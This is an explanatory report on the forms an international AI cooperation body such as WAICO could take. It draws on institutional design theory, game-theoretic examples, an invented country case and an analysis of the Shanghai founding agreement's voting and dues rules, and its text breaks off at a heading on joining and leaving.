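# Forms an international AI cooperation organisation can take, and how such bodies develop

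## What an AI cooperation organisation is and three forms it could take

An AI cooperation organisation is an international body through which governments work together on artificial intelligence. Some are loose partnerships based on a joint declaration. Others are intergovernmental organisations, which are permanent bodies that states create by treaty. They have their own organs and budget, and legal personality, which lets them sign contracts and employ people. The newest of these is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

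A founding treaty leaves open much of what the body will do from day to day. WAICO might become chiefly a place where ministers meet, an agency that provides training and computing time, or the hub of a group of countries that run the same AI systems. The form matters to a government deciding whether to join, because a country whose tax office and hospitals run on the group's software will find it much harder to leave than one that only attends a yearly meeting.

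### From a proposal to a working body

Founding an intergovernmental organisation takes several steps, and a project can stall at any of them. A government proposes the body and diplomats negotiate a treaty. Ministers then sign it, which signals that their states intend to join. Ratification, usually after a vote in the national legislature, commits a state in law, and the treaty sets how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. Once it is in force, the members hold a first meeting of the governing organ, adopt rules of procedure and a budget, choose a head, and hire a secretariat, the permanent staff that carries out the organisation's decisions.

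WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a roundup of that day's votes by the state news agency Xinhua. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 by then, and China was the first of them to ratify. "Founding member" here covers states that have signed but may take years to ratify, or may never do so. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that three ratifications are enough for the organisation to start, so it could open with only three of its 38 signatories as members.

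Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, offer a rough five-point measure of how complete such a body is. It gives one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, independent funding, a voting procedure and clear membership terms. In June 2026, a month before the signing, WAICO scored one. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020 and the OECD now hosts, scored four. The July agreement has since given WAICO a charter and voting rules. It also provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, though that does not in itself give the Secretariat any staff. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the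 signing.

A determined sponsor can complete the later steps. China also initiated and hosts the International Organization for Mediation, which was inaugurated in Hong Kong in October 2025 with representatives of more than 30 founding states attending, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to join IOMed* (2025).

### How WAICO came about

The idea goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration China issued in 2023. SESEC identifies two of its principles as the basis for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in how states deploy AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations. The declaration did not create an organisation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, in a speech that Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)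 quotes.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where he also released a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. Chinese sources presented the new body as a response to calls from the Global South to bridge what Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) calls the "digital and intelligence divide". President Xi Jinping took the proposal to other leaders on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. He hoped that the organisation would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

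Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories. Guterres attended the ceremony. Five more states signed on 31 July.

WAICO joined what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none in charge of the others. In about six weeks of summer 2026, the G7 discussed AI in France, the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union held its own AI summit there, and China hosted the Shanghai conference (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). WAICO's supporters and critics disagree about its place among these bodies. A commentary from the state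 broadcaster CGTN (2025) called it "complementary, not contradictory". Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, counts it among the "parallel institutions" that Beijing is building under its own leadership. Either view could turn out to be right, depending on what WAICO produces.

### The three forms

A diplomatic forum is a body that mainly produces meetings, statements and agreed positions. The UN's Global Dialogue is a clear example. Its first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states and followed more than 1,500 written submissions. The Dialogue's present mandate provides for only one more session. Caster comes closest to describing WAICO as a forum. In his contribution to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak institute, he argues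 that WAICO can serve China's purposes without displacing any existing body. It only has to make Chinese approaches seem normal to its members, who then promote them in more influential forums. Guterres described the appeal of a forum to the countries taking part when he told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

A development agency mainly produces training, money, equipment or services for members that lack them. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body, because its appeal to members lies in the AI capabilities it could offer them. Governments do want help of this kind. According to Tanner and colleagues, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, while most other groups ranked safety first. SESEC also lists capacity-building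 first among WAICO's work priorities, followed by a platform that matches suppliers of AI with countries that need it. But Blablová is sceptical that WAICO will deliver. On present evidence, she sees it mostly as an "institutionalized container" for AI activities that China already runs country by country. One way to test any claim that WAICO has become an agency is therefore to ask whether members receive anything through it that they would not have got from China directly.

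A shared technological sphere is a group of states that use the same models, chips, cloud services and technical rules, which makes it easier for them to work with one another than with outsiders. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, thinks China's strategy is to make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, "the global default". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that a Chinese open-weight model near the top of the rankings, and much cheaper to operate than its leading American rivals, strengthens China's position when it invites countries to help set rules in Shanghai. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, sees both great powers building blocs, the United States through control of core technologies such as advanced chips, and China through access, training, infrastructure and multilateral institutions.

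A sphere can form without a treaty organisation. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, rests on a nonbinding declaration and had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. One of its projects is a platform that would verify the origin of chips and speed their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Countries can also sign up with more than one camp, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

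A sphere is held together by lock-in, a state in which the drawbacks of changing supplier or system outweigh the benefits. Open-weight models make lock-in harder to create. García Herrero observes that American laboratories tie users to their own platforms, whereas nobody can charge a lasting premium for weights that anyone may copy. A country can also keep a downloaded model whatever happens to its relations with China. If a WAICO sphere did lock its members in, it would more probably do so through chips, cloud contracts or staff who know only one system than through the models themselves.

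These are ideal types, simplified cases to compare real organisations with. Xi's list at APEC included elements of all three, and so do the functions in WAICO's founding agreement. One form can also develop from another. Blablová suggests that Chinese norms may spread "with infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". If so, an agency that delivers enough equipment would create a sphere without its members ever voting for one.

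Bilal Habib Qazi, of the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, divides the possibilities differently. He asks whether WAICO will be a platform for shared benefit or a venue where a rising power sets terms that smaller states must accept. This question of control applies equally to a forum, an agency or a sphere. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, proposed a fourth form, a regulator. Citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, it argued for a treaty body with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The functions that Magliveras lists from the signed agreement don't include inspections, so for WAICO the regulator remains a proposal.

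Any of the three forms can use standards and certification. A technical standard is a written specification used to check a product, a test or a management process. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, company or state meets a standard. Under mutual recognition, states accept one another's test results or certificates. Under jurisdictional certification, a more ambitious scheme, an international body certifies a state's whole system of AI regulation instead of individual products or companies. A forum might only endorse a standard. An agency could also pay for a laboratory that helps a poor member meet it. In a sphere, meeting the standard becomes a condition of entering the market.

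### How to tell them apart

The table describes the pure version of each form. The last row gives the earliest evidence of each form that an observer could check. Speeches do not count, because a host can promise training or common standards years before anyone pays for them. Wide use of Chinese models among members does not count either, because non-members can download the same models.

| Feature | Diplomatic forum | Development agency | Shared technological sphere |
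|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Meetings, declarations, joint positions | Courses, grants, equipment, computing time | Common systems, specifications and tests |
| Who pays | Members, through modest dues; the host often covers the venue | A few richer members and outside donors | Vendors and state lenders at first, then users through their contracts |
| Staff it needs | Diplomats, interpreters, a small drafting team | Trainers, project managers, auditors | Engineers, testers, procurement specialists |
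| How far decisions bind | Politically; a state can ignore a declaration | Through conditions on those who take the money | Through compatibility and purchasing rules, often with no treaty duty |
| What a member gains | A voice and contacts | Skills and services it could not afford | Cheap working systems and easy exchange with other members |
| What an outsider loses | A say in the text | Access to the funds | Sales, or the cost of adapting its products |
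| What leaving costs | The seat | Current projects and future funding | New systems, retraining, fresh tests |
| First outward sign | A calendar of plenaries and a first joint statement | A project budget and an open call for applications | A member's public tender that requires the organisation's specification |

Merova, an invented low-income country of eleven million people, joins an AI cooperation organisation in January. Its digital ministry has forty staff, the government owns one small data centre, and no local company trains AI models.

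If the organisation is a forum, the ministry receives a draft declaration on AI in public services in March and has three weeks to comment. The official responsible, who also handles telecoms licences, asks for a sentence on languages with little digital text, because most Merovan farmers speak one. In September she flies to Shanghai for the plenary, where members keep a weaker version of the sentence. Merova's diplomats cite it at the United Nations in November, and a dozen other members back them. By December, no Merovan ministry works any differently. The country next door, which did not join, had no say in the text but has lost nothing else.

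If the organisation is an agency, the same official spends February filling in an application form. A programme officer visits in April, and by June thirty civil servants are on a six-week course. The organisation also pays for computing time to build a crop-disease tool in the farmers' language, on condition that Merova accounts for the money every quarter. The tool reaches two districts in October. The neighbour gets none of this support. At the end of the year, Merova's government worries about the next funding round, because it cannot afford the computing time itself and several of its trainees have already left for private firms.

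In a sphere, Merova begins the year by buying software to answer taxpayers' questions. It chooses the open-weight model that most members use, on a cloud service that follows the organisation's specification, and borrows the money from a state bank in the largest member country. By summer, Merova's customs office can exchange declarations with two other members without retyping them, and lorries wait less at the border. In September, the finance ministry starts to require the organisation's certificate from all new suppliers. A software firm from a neighbouring country, which holds a different certificate, is unwilling to pay for a second round of tests and drops out of the bidding. These changes came about through a loan, a contract and a purchasing rule, without an order from any plenary.

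Suppose Merova then wants to leave. The legal procedure could be the same for all three forms. Magliveras notes that WAICO's agreement, for example, requires at least a year's written notice and payment of what the member owes. If Merova leaves the forum, it loses its seat. If it leaves the agency, the crop tool stops when the computing time runs out, unless another donor supplies more. If it leaves the sphere, it could keep using the model, because nobody can recall weights it has already downloaded. But it would have to replace the cloud contract, the customs link and the purchasing rule, and a year might not be long enough to do that.

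## What theory predicts about the choice of form

Merova's three imagined years differ because the organisation deals with a different problem in each: agreeing on a text, paying for something a poor state cannot afford, and making separate systems work together. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) builds a general theory on problems of this kind. It argues that states create institutions to further their own goals and design each one to address the obstacles to cooperation they face.

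The theory covers five features of an institution. Membership is who may join, and scope is the range of issues the institution deals with. Centralisation is how much one body does on behalf of all the members, from collecting statistics to judging disputes. Control is how members make decisions, especially their voting rules. Flexibility is how easily members can adjust when circumstances change.

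The theory also covers the obstacles to cooperation. States may have a reason to cheat, which is an enforcement problem. They may all want a deal but prefer different versions of it, which is a distribution problem. There may be many of them, and they may be very unequal. They may also be unsure what others are doing, what others want or how the world works. Sixteen conjectures link these obstacles to the features, and the table gives those most relevant to AI.

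| Obstacle | How it arises in AI | Design to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about behaviour | No government can see inside another's laboratories | A central body that collects and shares information |
| Uncertainty about the world | Nobody knows what AI will do in five years | Pooled research, vetoes, rules that are easy to revise |
| Uncertainty about aims | A state may join only to weaken the rules | Entry conditions that cost something to meet |
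| Distribution | Each state prefers its own firms' standard | Wide membership, several issues in one package |
| Unequal contributors | One member pays for most of the computing time | More control for the member that pays |
| Many members | Dozens of states sign | More central work, less control for each state, rules that are harder to revise |

These expectations can conflict. Rules for a fast-moving technology need to be easy to revise, but each additional member makes revision slower and harder. Koremenos and colleagues point out that the forty or so countries in a typical commodity agreement renegotiate it much less often than the G7 renegotiates its monetary agreements. WAICO has 38 signatories, about as many as a typical commodity agreement.

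Entry conditions help show which states intend to cooperate. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to bring their domestic rules into line with its own, so a state that makes those changes probably means to cooperate. Membership reveals much less when joining is easy. Guey and colleagues found no test of values or type of government in WAICO's proposed design, so joining it would be weak evidence of a state's intentions.

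### A standard that both states want to share

Suppose Merova and a neighbouring country each need a way to test AI software for public offices. Merova's officials know test A, and the neighbour's know test B. If both countries used the same test, firms could sell in both after paying for only one test. The numbers are points of benefit per year.

| Choices | Merova | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Both use test A | 4 | 3 |
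| Both use test B | 3 | 4 |
| They use different tests | 1 | 1 |

Once both use test A, the neighbour would lose two points if it alone went back to test B, and Merova would lose three by switching. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, so they don't need inspectors. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Koremenos and colleagues give technical standards as an example of an issue with no enforcement problem, and expect open membership in such cases because everyone gains when more states take part. The two governments only need a way to settle on one test, which a forum can provide.

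Agreeing on a common test may still be hard. Suppose the firms behind the chosen test come to dominate both markets, so that their home state gets 8 points and the other gets 2. Both states would still do better with the same test than with different ones, and an agreement would still hold once reached. But each government now gets six more points if its own test is chosen, so it may hold out for years. In *Rational Design* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal cite television standards as an example. States had long found it difficult to agree on a common standard, although all would have gained from one, because they worried about their future competitiveness.

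One way to resolve this is to add a second issue to the talks. Merova accepts test B, and the neighbour contributes three points towards a testing laboratory in Merova, leaving each with five. The forum that brokers this deal and then manages the laboratory's money has begun to work as an agency.

### A risky system that both states should hold back

Now take two large states, X and Y, each able to release a powerful but dangerous AI system.

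| Choices | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| X releases, Y holds back | 4 | 0 |
| X holds back, Y releases | 0 | 4 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 |

X gains a point by releasing, whatever Y does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if Y does not release, and 1 instead of 0 if Y does. The same is true for Y, so both release and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a joint declaration does not change the payoffs.

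The outcome can change if the states face this choice every year. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has released, then releases every year after that. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point next year is worth today. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 4 this year and, if its rival notices by next year, 1 every year after that, which is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Holding back is better when *d* is above 1/3.

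If the rival takes four years to notice, the cheat collects 4 points four times. Holding back is then the better choice only when *d*⁴ is above 1/3, which means *d* must be above about 0.76. If the rival never notices, cheating is always the better choice. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by this threshold, the lowest weight on the future that can sustain cooperation. Quick detection lowers the threshold, so an agreement on restraint needs monitoring, unlike an agreement on a common test.

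The monitoring body does not need the power to punish. Under the OECD's 1998 Anti-Bribery Convention, national courts enforce the rules, while a central inspection system makes sure states police their own firms.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI is easier to monitor than the comparison with nuclear material suggests. Training the most advanced models takes very large data centres, and many steps in the supply chain for their chips have only one to three companies. He also proposes barring advanced chip exports to states without certified regulation, to make cheating less attractive. He acknowledges that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or dispersed training make concentrated computing power less important. Verification is also hard to negotiate. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International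 Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that states may fear exposing their secrets, and that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed.

The payoffs depend on what governments believe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Similarly, if governments came to think that a dangerous AI release would also hurt the state responsible, the 4 in the table might fall to 2. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival that holds back, and each state would mainly need assurance that the other saw the danger too. A scientific panel that both trusted could provide some of that assurance. Whether AI needs an enforcement body therefore depends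 partly on how dangerous the systems are and to whom, which is disputed.

### One state that pays for everyone

A development agency can start without solving either game. For example, a computing service shared by ten members might cost 10 points a year. The host state would gain 12 points from it, through goodwill and new customers for its firms, and each of the other nine would gain 2. The host would still be 2 points ahead after paying the whole cost. No enforcement is needed because the other members only have to accept the service.

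The arrangement lasts only as long as the host gains more from the service than it spends on it. If the host's gain drops to 8 points, it will stop paying for the service, even though the service costs 10 points and the group would still gain 26. The other members could keep the service going by contributing half a point each, which would reduce the host's share of the cost to 5.5. But each would prefer that the other eight pay, so the enforcement problem returns as unpaid dues.

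Koremenos and colleagues expect members that contribute more to demand more control, and the other members to grant it to keep them in the organisation. In the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the larger economies supply the capital and hold most of the votes. A sponsor can also have influence without extra votes, since the power to withhold money gives leverage, as it does for the World Bank over weaker states. If the theory is right, an AI agency that depends on one sponsor should give that sponsor more say than other members, through votes, the budget or appointments.

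### What scholars have proposed for AI

Ho, Snidal and colleagues identified tasks that might need doing internationally and divided them among four model bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems for countries the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to models.

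A broader literature review, LawAI's *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. The table compares the two schemes and adds the nearest of the three forms.

| Maas and Villalobos's model | Usual precedent | Nearest of Ho and colleagues' four | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The UN climate panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | A forum, though of experts instead of diplomats |
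| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20, OECD | None | Diplomatic forum |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | A forum at first; closer to a sphere if market access depends on the rules |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | None |
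| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | None |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | None |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | Development agency |

Forums and agencies have clear counterparts in both schemes, but no model matches the shared technological sphere. Most of these scholars were designing solutions to common problems, but a sphere also serves one group of states in competition with another. The nearest proposals in the LawAI review come from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It proposed both a coalition that would, among other things, offer competitive alternatives to Chinese-made digital infrastructure, and a joint effort by allies to fund AI in line with democratic values.

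An especially large number of proposals concern enforcement, often calling for "an IAEA for AI". WAICO's functions have more to do with common standards and provision, where a government gives up less and has less reason to cheat.

Ho and colleagues doubt that providing access to AI would by itself do much for poor countries, which may lack the training, infrastructure and local firms to make use of it. They also warn that an agency that shared AI freely could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

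### Rival bodies or one central body

States that dislike an existing organisation can take the issue to another one. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO, which had stronger enforcement. States can also create a new body to contest the rules of existing ones, which Morse and Keohane (2014) call competitive regime creation.

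Guey and colleagues think this is the best description of WAICO. They compared fifteen AI institutions and agreements and found that only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combined membership open to every state with an agenda centred on sovereignty and development. They treat this gap as the reason WAICO was created. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion, because they studied the proposal before there was a treaty. They also left out the International Telecommunication Union, which is open to all states and works to close the digital divide, arguing that it is a technical agency and not a general AI body. Even if the gap is real, filling it does not mean contesting anyone's rules, and CGTN's description of WAICO as complementary would fit just as well. Evidence of competition would be WAICO rules that members could not follow while also following those of the OECD or the UN.

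According to Guey and colleagues' summary, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found that dividing AI governance among many institutions, rather than giving it to a single body, has real drawbacks. It also has benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. A central body saves states from negotiating the same question many times, which matters to small governments. Merova's small ministry, for example, could hardly follow every AI framework. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from the paradox that there are many such frameworks, yet only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important ones.

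One worry about centralisation, reported in the LawAI review, is that very many states reach consensus slowly and agree only to the minimum that all of them will accept. The review also cites Howard's argument that central control over access to the most advanced systems would entrench already powerful laboratories.

The games suggest that whether one institution is better than several depends on the task. Rival standards bodies are harmful because they can recreate between blocs the mismatched standards that each body removed within its own bloc. Rival agencies may help a poor country, since it can get computing time from one and training from another. An agreement on restraint has to include every state that could release the dangerous system, however many institutions there are.

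In practice, governments have not chosen a single central body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several institutions with different functions, and the crowded summer of 2026 fits that prediction.

### What function leaves unexplained

Koremenos and colleagues, in *Rational Design*, compared the conjectures of rational design theory with eight case studies, on subjects from NATO enlargement to prisoners of war. Nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. The best-supported conjecture, which links uncertainty about the world to flexible rules, had support in all five studies that examined it.

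The prediction that states would keep membership small where cheating was a danger failed in all three studies that addressed it. Its proponents explain the failure with the example of a river. If German factories pollute the water that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement that leaves Germany out is useless to the Dutch. By the same reasoning, a pact on dangerous AI systems that excluded the United States or China would leave out a state whose restraint it most needed.

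The success rate calls for some caution because the contributors belonged to the same project, concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their cases, and did not have to test them against rival theories. Only one study examined whether larger contributors get more control, and it found qualified support, so there is little evidence for a prediction that matters a great deal to any agency with one rich sponsor.

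The theory's most serious omission is power. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, observes that distribution problems appear in six of the eight cases, and that earlier scholars expected the strongest states to decide the outcome in such situations. He adds that the theory covers only institutions that states negotiate, although some are imposed and others grow without anyone designing them. This limits its use for AI, because a sphere can grow out of loans, purchases and the lock-in that follows. In the standards game, a state with a large enough market could adopt its own test and wait for its neighbours to follow.

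A design can suit the problem and still fail because of who proposed it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which in theory suits the restraint game. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Domestic politics affects whether states sign a treaty. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that some bodies stay informal partly because of domestic politics and bargaining between states, not only because of the problem they address. The LawAI review notes a shift in US policy from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. Pax Silica's declaration fits that shift, so its informality may be weak evidence of what a chip partnership needs.

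Prestige probably plays a part too, although the evidence is indirect. Hatz cites Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the space race and its possible parallel in the rivalry between the United States and China. That research concerns technology, not organisations, but a government that wants to be recognised as a leader in AI can gain some recognition by hosting a headquarters, whatever work is done there. Natorski finds another motive in the language of UN and OECD texts, which present AI as the start of a new era. If old solutions no longer apply, governments can justify new frameworks even where an existing body could do the work.

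Founders also copy features of existing organisations. Koremenos and colleagues regard this as rational when a feature has worked well in a similar setting, but AI proposals often borrow from very different settings. France and Canada, for example, first planned GPAI as an intergovernmental panel modelled on the IPCC. Critics of that model point out that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that AI research had nothing comparable.

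Staff of existing organisations may carry designs from one body to the next. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how these staff regularly help states design new organisations, and can gain wide discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want.

Governments that copy an existing design may also overlook the years it took to make the original work. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took on its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. A government that modelled an AI body on today's IAEA would be copying the result of forty years of bargaining after the agency opened.

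## What the Shanghai founding agreement allows

WAICO's founding agreement settles who may join, how members vote and how they share the costs. It leaves nearly everything about the organisation's daily work to a Council that cannot take decisions until the agreement is in force, so members still have most of their bargaining to do. Magliveras analysed the agreement's main articles in August 2026.

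### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to widen international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide by making technology and services easier to obtain, and to address the risks of AI collectively. Article 3 lists WAICO's functions and restricts it to civilian AI, a limit that is not in Article 2.

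The civilian limit keeps WAICO out of military AI, where rival states have the most reason to distrust each other. The limit could be hard to apply, because a model that finds diseased crops in aerial photographs can be adapted to find military vehicles.

| Function in Article 3 | Form it serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match supply and demand among members | Agency or sphere | A broker helps poor members find suppliers; if the suppliers share one technical base, the buyers will come to share it too |
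| Strengthen cooperation on capacity-building | Agency | Members that lack skills receive training and technical help |
| Align strategies, governance rules and technical standards; build policy consensus; promote interoperability; share best practices | Forum and sphere | Consensus and best practices need only meetings; common standards let systems work together |
| Cooperate on science and technology and encourage an open-source ecosystem | Sphere, with some agency work | Members build on the same code; joint research may need funding |
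| Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process | Forum | The product is an agreed position |
| Cooperate with other international organisations | Forum | The work is mostly diplomatic |

The treaty therefore gives all three forms a legal basis. A forum could begin at the first Council session, but an agency would need a budget first. A sphere depends on members buying compatible systems, which Article 3 does not require them to do.

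None of the listed functions is specific to the fourth purpose, addressing risk. The list does not include testing models, assessing dangers or reporting incidents, so a member that wanted WAICO to do safety work would have to fit it under governance rules or best practices.

Three days after the signing, 孙 and 周 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, that the organisation would build capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The list leaves out computing time and equipment, which cost far more. They also reported that membership would not affect a state's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development.

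That assurance should appeal to a country such as Kazakhstan, which has signed up with both camps, and it is evidence against seeing WAICO as an exclusive bloc. But 孙 and 周 do not name the officials behind it, and countries can become locked in even when no treaty restricts them.

### The Council and its votes

Article 5 creates only two organs, the Council and the Secretariat, though the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. The Council's annual plenary elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The treaty does not define the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

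Under Article 7, a plenary can take decisions only if two-thirds of all members attend. Members decide by consensus, so a single objector can delay a proposal. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", the proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting vote for it. Magliveras counts one vote for each state and mentions no weighting by size or contribution.

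Two-thirds of the 38 members is 25.3, so 26 must attend. Two-thirds of 26 is 17.3, so a decision needs 18 votes if all 26 vote.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 46% |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 47% |

Fewer than half the members could therefore decide for the whole organisation at a thinly attended plenary. If all 38 voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so 13 states could block it. If only the minimum quorum attended, nine could block it.

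Magliveras gives lower figures: 13 votes in an organisation of 29 members, and one vote in an organisation of three. He seems to have rounded down, since 13 is 65 percent of 20, just short of two-thirds, and one is half of two. His figures would be right if one of the states present abstained and the Council followed the UN General Assembly's practice of treating abstainers as not voting. Nineteen votes would then count in the larger organisation, and 13 would be enough. In the smaller one, the only vote cast would decide the matter.

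Magliveras's underlying concern still holds after the correction. Once WAICO has the three ratifications that Article 15 requires, two states could take decisions in its name. He thinks this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement and defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation.

Those first decisions would matter more than most later ones, because the Council has to adopt rules of procedure, financial regulations and a scale of contributions. All three would already be in place when the other 35 signatories ratified. The newcomers could try to change them, but if only a quorum attended, nine states that liked the original rules could block the change. A government that cares how WAICO works therefore has a reason to ratify early.

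Council members have equal votes, contrary to the prediction that larger contributors obtain more control. China has one vote out of 38, and the others can outvote it once attempts to reach consensus have failed. Any extra say for China would have to come through the budget or appointments.

### Who pays

Under Article 9, members' annual contributions are one of several sources of income. The Council sets them on a scale based on each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the UPU model.

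By his account, the Universal Postal Union has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Article 151 of its General Regulations governs them. Each class stands for a number of units. The organisation divides its budget by the total number of units its members hold to find the cost of one unit, and each state pays for its own units.

Suppose WAICO has 38 members and an annual budget of $20 million, funded entirely by dues. The classes and the distribution of members in the table are invented. The units total 200, so each one costs $100,000.

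| Units per member | Number of members | Each pays | Share paid by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | $5 million | 25% |
| 20 | 3 | $2 million | 30% |
| 10 | 4 | $1 million | 20% |
| 3 | 12 | $300,000 | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | $100,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8 | $50,000 | 2% |

Merova, in the lowest dues class, would pay $50,000 a year for the same vote as the state that pays $5 million. The eighteen members in the bottom two classes would provide 7 percent of the dues but have exactly enough votes to pass a decision when only a quorum is present. A large contributor might hesitate to put much money into a budget that others can control.

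If WAICO opened with only three members, holding 50, 3 and 0.5 units, the member with 50 units would pay 93 percent of the dues. WAICO could therefore depend almost entirely on one government in its first years, even under a scale designed to spread the cost.

The scale may also change, because member governments amend the Universal Postal Union's (UPU) rules from time to time. A protocol to the UPU's Constitution takes effect on 1 January 2027. When WAICO's Council writes its financial regulations, it will need to decide whether a change in a country's UPU contribution class automatically changes its WAICO dues.

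Dues on this scale could pay for a secretariat, meetings and courses, but they would cover little of the cost of computing centres, so a substantial agency would need other income. Article 9 permits contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other bodies. The Council must approve each one, and the money may not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. If so, a member that wanted to give more than its dues would need another route. The UPU provides one by accepting voluntary contributions for programmes outside its regular budget.

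The safeguard against distortion could be weak. For example, a cloud company could offer WAICO free computing time for trainees. The Council would have little ground to refuse, because the gift would widen access to AI, one of the organisation's purposes. Two years later, several hundred civil servants might know how to use only that company's platform.

WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that it could sell services to members, outsiders or other organisations. The UPU's cooperatives are subsidiary bodies that provide services in return for contributions from member countries, and WAICO's Council could use its power to create subsidiary bodies in a similar way. For example, ten members might pay for a shared computing service while the other 28 stayed out. WAICO would then have started to work as an agency without amending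 its treaty.

### Joining and leaving

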